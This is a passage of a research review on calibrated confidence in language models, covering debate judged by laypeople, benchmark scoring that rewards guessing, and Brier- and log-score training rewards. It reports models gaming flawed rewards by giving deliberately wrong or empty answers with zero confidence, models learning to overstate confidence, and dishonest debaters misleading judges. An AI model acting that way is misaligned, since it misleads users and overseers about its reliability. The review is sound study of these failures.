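Every question in these experiments had a settled answer, and the debaters were told to defend one side. An honest debater on an open question may have to give a probability such as 70 per cent, which a judge cannot test with a quotation or a single outcome.

Suppose a town asks two AI systems whether its bridge will reopen by 1 June, and a resident judges the debate. The honest debater puts the chance at 70 per cent. The opponent says the bridge will certainly open late because the steel arrived two weeks behind schedule, and correctly quotes the delivery note. The honest debater replies that it already accounted for the late steel in its estimate.

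The resident could not learn who is right by checking the quotation, and the check might favour the opponent, who has a document and expresses no doubt. Waiting until June may not help either, because the opponent will seem to have been right if the bridge happens to open late.

The resident can learn more from **base rates**. Suppose the honest debater shows that the steel came late for ten earlier repairs, and six of them still finished on schedule. Even one on-time finish would challenge the opponent's claim, because it shows that late steel does not guarantee a late opening. The opponent must then explain why this repair is different. But the ten cases do not confirm the 70 per cent estimate, because six successes in ten are almost exactly as likely if the true chance is 50 per cent. A judge can therefore use a few counterexamples to discredit false certainty, but an honest moderate estimate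 remains hard to verify.

The resident might also ignore the base rate. *Man and machine* (2026), which reviews research on human and automated judgment in courts, cites experimental evidence that jurors and professional judges are prone to this error.

A **past record** would also reveal the opponent's overconfidence sooner than it would show that the honest debater's estimates were accurate. If a system is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims certainty, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of ten such claims will be wrong. Distinguishing a true rate of 70 per cent from one of 80 per cent takes about a hundred outcomes. Public tests such as *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares AI forecasts with those of the general public and expert forecasters, can supply a record of that length. However, researchers often have two copies of the same model debate each other, as Khan,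 Rahman, Carro and their respective colleagues did. Both sides then have the same general record, so the resident would need to know how often the model had been right when it claimed certainty in a debate.

**Related questions** can test whether a debater's probabilities are consistent. Before the bridge can open, workers must fit the steel, the concrete must set in time, and the bridge must pass an inspection. The honest debater might give these steps chances of 90, 90 and 87 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones succeed, which multiply to about 70 per cent. The resident can then ask the opponent which number is too high. If the opponent disputes only the inspection, it would have to put the chance of passing at about 6 per cent to bring the total below 5 per cent. The resident could judge that narrower dispute more easily, perhaps by asking the inspector.

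In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure in which one AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims and another assigns each a probability. The first system must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and it loses if it cannot find a faulty one. This prevents a dishonest debater from winning by splitting an easy question into parts too hard for anyone to check. They prove that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, provided that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. They have not tested the procedure on human judges. Consistent probabilities can also be poorly calibrated, since a debater could give every smaller claim 99 per cent and be overconfident about all of them.

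Even with a careful judge, the honest debater may not stick to an estimate of 70 per cent. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's side. A debater scores −0.51 if the judge says 70 per cent and −0.07 if the judge says 95 per cent. So although the judge does best by being calibrated, the debater gains by being more persuasive. If claiming certainty persuades the judge, training on this score will teach both debaters to claim it. Developers could instead apply a proper scoring rule to the debater's own stated probability, but only on questions whose outcomes eventually become known.

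### The comparison still missing

None of these debate experiments compared how untrained judges respond to probabilities stated by a calibrated AI system and by an overconfident one. The closest studies of AI advice tested parts of that comparison. Li and colleagues varied an AI's stated confidence, but each participant saw only one version, and no opponent challenged the AI. Schoenegger and colleagues did not measure which of their two assistants people would trust or reward.

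It is therefore unknown whether an opponent would help lay judges recognise a good 70 per cent estimate. An honest debater might expose false certainty by giving counterexamples that a judge would not have found alone. An overconfident debater might instead present an opponent's 30 per cent doubt as an admission of weakness. A test would need many questions with known outcomes, and debaters who agreed on the evidence but stated different probabilities. It would also need to record which debater the judges preferred before and after they learned the outcomes.

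How lay judges assess well-calibrated probabilities would matter for training, because developers can use judges' verdicts as rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate for this purpose, but its judges decide whether an answer is correct, not whether a probability is well calibrated.

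## Training and testing language models on stated confidence

When a question has a known answer, developers can use a program instead of a human judge to compare the model's answer with the correct one. Any human preference for confident wording then has no effect on the score. But a program that only counts right answers still rewards guessing over admitting doubt.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

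Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. A random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

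They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other widely used tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) still give no credit for abstaining.

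OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question, getting 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent of the questions, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

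This marking is a form of hit counting. Hit counting doesn't reward overconfidence when forecasters must always give a number, but when they are allowed to decline, it favours those who never do.

Developers often mark answers the same way in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the kinds that earn a reward. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on models that answer from retrieved documents, reports a calibration error of 32 percentage points. Many wrong answers came with more than 80 per cent confidence. When the reward depends only on correctness, these earn the same score as wrong answers given with little confidence.

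### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and penalising errors to match. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2, and one with a 70 per cent chance has −0.2. A model that puts its chance at 95 per cent when it is really 70 will answer, and lose an average of 0.2 points each time.

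Other scoring schemes set a threshold in the same way. *I-CALM* (2026) tells the model that a right answer gains 1 point, "I don't know" gains 0.4 and a wrong answer loses 1, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 70 per cent confident. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points for an error, which sets the threshold at 80 per cent, but does not tell the products it tests about this scoring.

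In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report that it matters whether a model is told the penalty for errors. They gave SimpleQA to four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard lowered every model's score, Gemini's from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have rejected it even though it made the models more reliable. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the safeguard raised every score, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55.

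The test also showed that the models were overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. When a model abstains, the user also learns only that its confidence is below some level. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to follow whatever threshold it is given, whereas some earlier methods fixed one in advance. A stated probability is more flexible still, because each user can compare it with their own threshold.

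### A reward for the right number

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give an answer followed by a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between *q* and that 1 or 0. This squared gap is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the average reward for an answer is highest when *q* equals the probability that the answer is right.

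If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when *q* equals *p*, leaving *p*². Since *p*² increases with *p*, the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right and another has 30, a model that states its confidence honestly scores 0.36 on average with the first and 0.09 with the second.

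The reward for correctness is essential because a model can always produce an answer that is certain to be wrong. Without that reward, the expected reward for honest confidence is −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the squared gap alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct.

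The weight on the squared gap also matters. If the squared gap counted double, the expected reward for honest confidence would be 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. The model would then do better to answer wrongly on purpose with zero confidence than to try a hard question. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that the weight Damani and colleagues gave the squared gap is the largest that avoids this problem. They also found models deliberately giving wrong answers in practical datasets when the reward encouraged it.

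Adding the logarithmic score to the reward for correctness has the same flaw, because a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward on average whenever the chance of being right is below about 65 per cent. Damani and colleagues showed this with a game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and predicted the next. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. When trained with the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34 per cent of the time. The problem did not appear when they used the logarithmic score on ordinary questions, so a flawed reward may not always cause visible harm.

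This reward is closely related to the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong one scores −*t*, and the model answers only when *q* exceeds *t*. This is the threshold test with its scores scaled down. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer scores *q* − *q*²/2 and a wrong one scores −*q*²/2. Doubling these scores gives exactly Damani and colleagues' reward. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward by this averaging, and Tan and colleagues prove that the connection holds for a whole family of rewards. Training on the squared gap therefore prepares a model for users with any threshold.

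Some of the proper rewards that Tan and colleagues tested penalise slight overconfidence less than equal underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Honest confidence earns the most under all of them, but training is imperfect, and the models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

### What the training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the answer would often be uncertain. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers.

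| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness minus squared gap | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. After ordinary training, the model stated 90 to 100 per cent confidence in nearly every answer, although more than a third were wrong. Asking that model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced calibration error only from 37 to 34 points.

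The method improved resolution less than calibration. The model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while a model that gave every answer 62 per cent confidence would have scored 0.24. Most of the gain came from the model no longer claiming near-certainty, and a smaller part from its separating right answers from wrong ones. The method worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 36 to 23 points.

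*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score without giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly, because the model answers first and training adjusts only the confidence it states afterwards. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, this reduced the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 35 to 2 points and left its accuracy at 63 per cent. Resolution also improved. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model was more confident in the right one 86 per cent of the time, up from 59.

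Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tried two remedies that Leng and colleagues devised for preference training, neither of which uses the true answers. These left calibration errors of 33 and 36 points on TriviaQA, about the same as with no remedy. Checking confidence against the true answers seems to make a large difference.

Developers have a reason to want calibrated models even if users don't ask for them. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question many times and found that weighting each answer by its stated confidence produced better final answers than a simple majority vote. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on it for questions with several possible answers.

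### Where the method stops working

These rewards require checkable answers. For their mathematics training, Damani and colleagues kept only problems with numerical answers, because errors in automatic marking can make training unstable. A forecast about a bridge opening can earn a reward only after the date has passed, and a judgment about whether an essay is persuasive may never have a correct answer.

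Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model or a reward model trained on human preferences could supply the marks instead. But a model trained this way learns to predict the grader's marks. If lay judges accept 90 per cent of a model's answers when only 70 per cent are right, the model earns the highest reward by stating 90 per cent confidence. Its stated confidence would then match how often the judges accept its answers but exceed how often those answers are right. Automatic graders make such mistakes too. Four of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' review use language models for grading, which may sometimes mark a wrong bluff as correct.

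Calibration also carries over only partly to new subjects. On tests other than HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained their model on general knowledge, and its calibration error on medical exam questions fell from 45 to 11 points. On everyday reasoning questions the error stayed at about 29 points, although the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Both groups trained only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

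An easy test can hide a model's overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, all of Damani and colleagues' models were right about 90 per cent of the time. The model trained only on correctness stated 85 to 100 per cent confidence, as it did on every test, so it seemed well calibrated. An overseer who tried it only on easy questions would have no reason to distrust it on harder ones.

Later preference training could also undo the improvement. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards. Reward models often give higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, and even a moderate preference of this kind could distort calibration. Suppose a developer keeps Damani and colleagues' reward but adds a bonus of *b* × *q*, where *q* is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability *p* of being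 correct, the best confidence to state is then *p* + *b*/2, up to a maximum of 1. With *b* at 0.5, a model that should say 70 per cent does best by saying 95, which turns forecaster A into forecaster B. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested whether their models stayed calibrated after further training on human preferences.

### Would users prefer the calibrated model?

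Both groups checked their models' confidence against correct answers, and neither asked people to use the models. LACIE, a 2024 method that Bani-Harouni and colleagues include in their comparison, rewards a model based on how a listener interprets its confidence, but the listener in training is another language model. There seems to be no published test of whether lay users would choose a model trained with these rewards over an equally accurate but overconfident one.

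Damani and colleagues have released their models, which would suit such a test. Two versions of the same system answer HotpotQA questions with almost equal accuracy, 63.0 and 62.1 per cent. The first gives near-certain confidence throughout, while the second varies its confidence with its chance of being right. Someone who only counted right answers would slightly prefer the overconfident version. Li and colleagues' participants trusted an overconfident AI as much as a calibrated one until they learned about its record. Users who checked the answers might come to trust the overconfident version less, because more than a third of its near-certain answers would be wrong.
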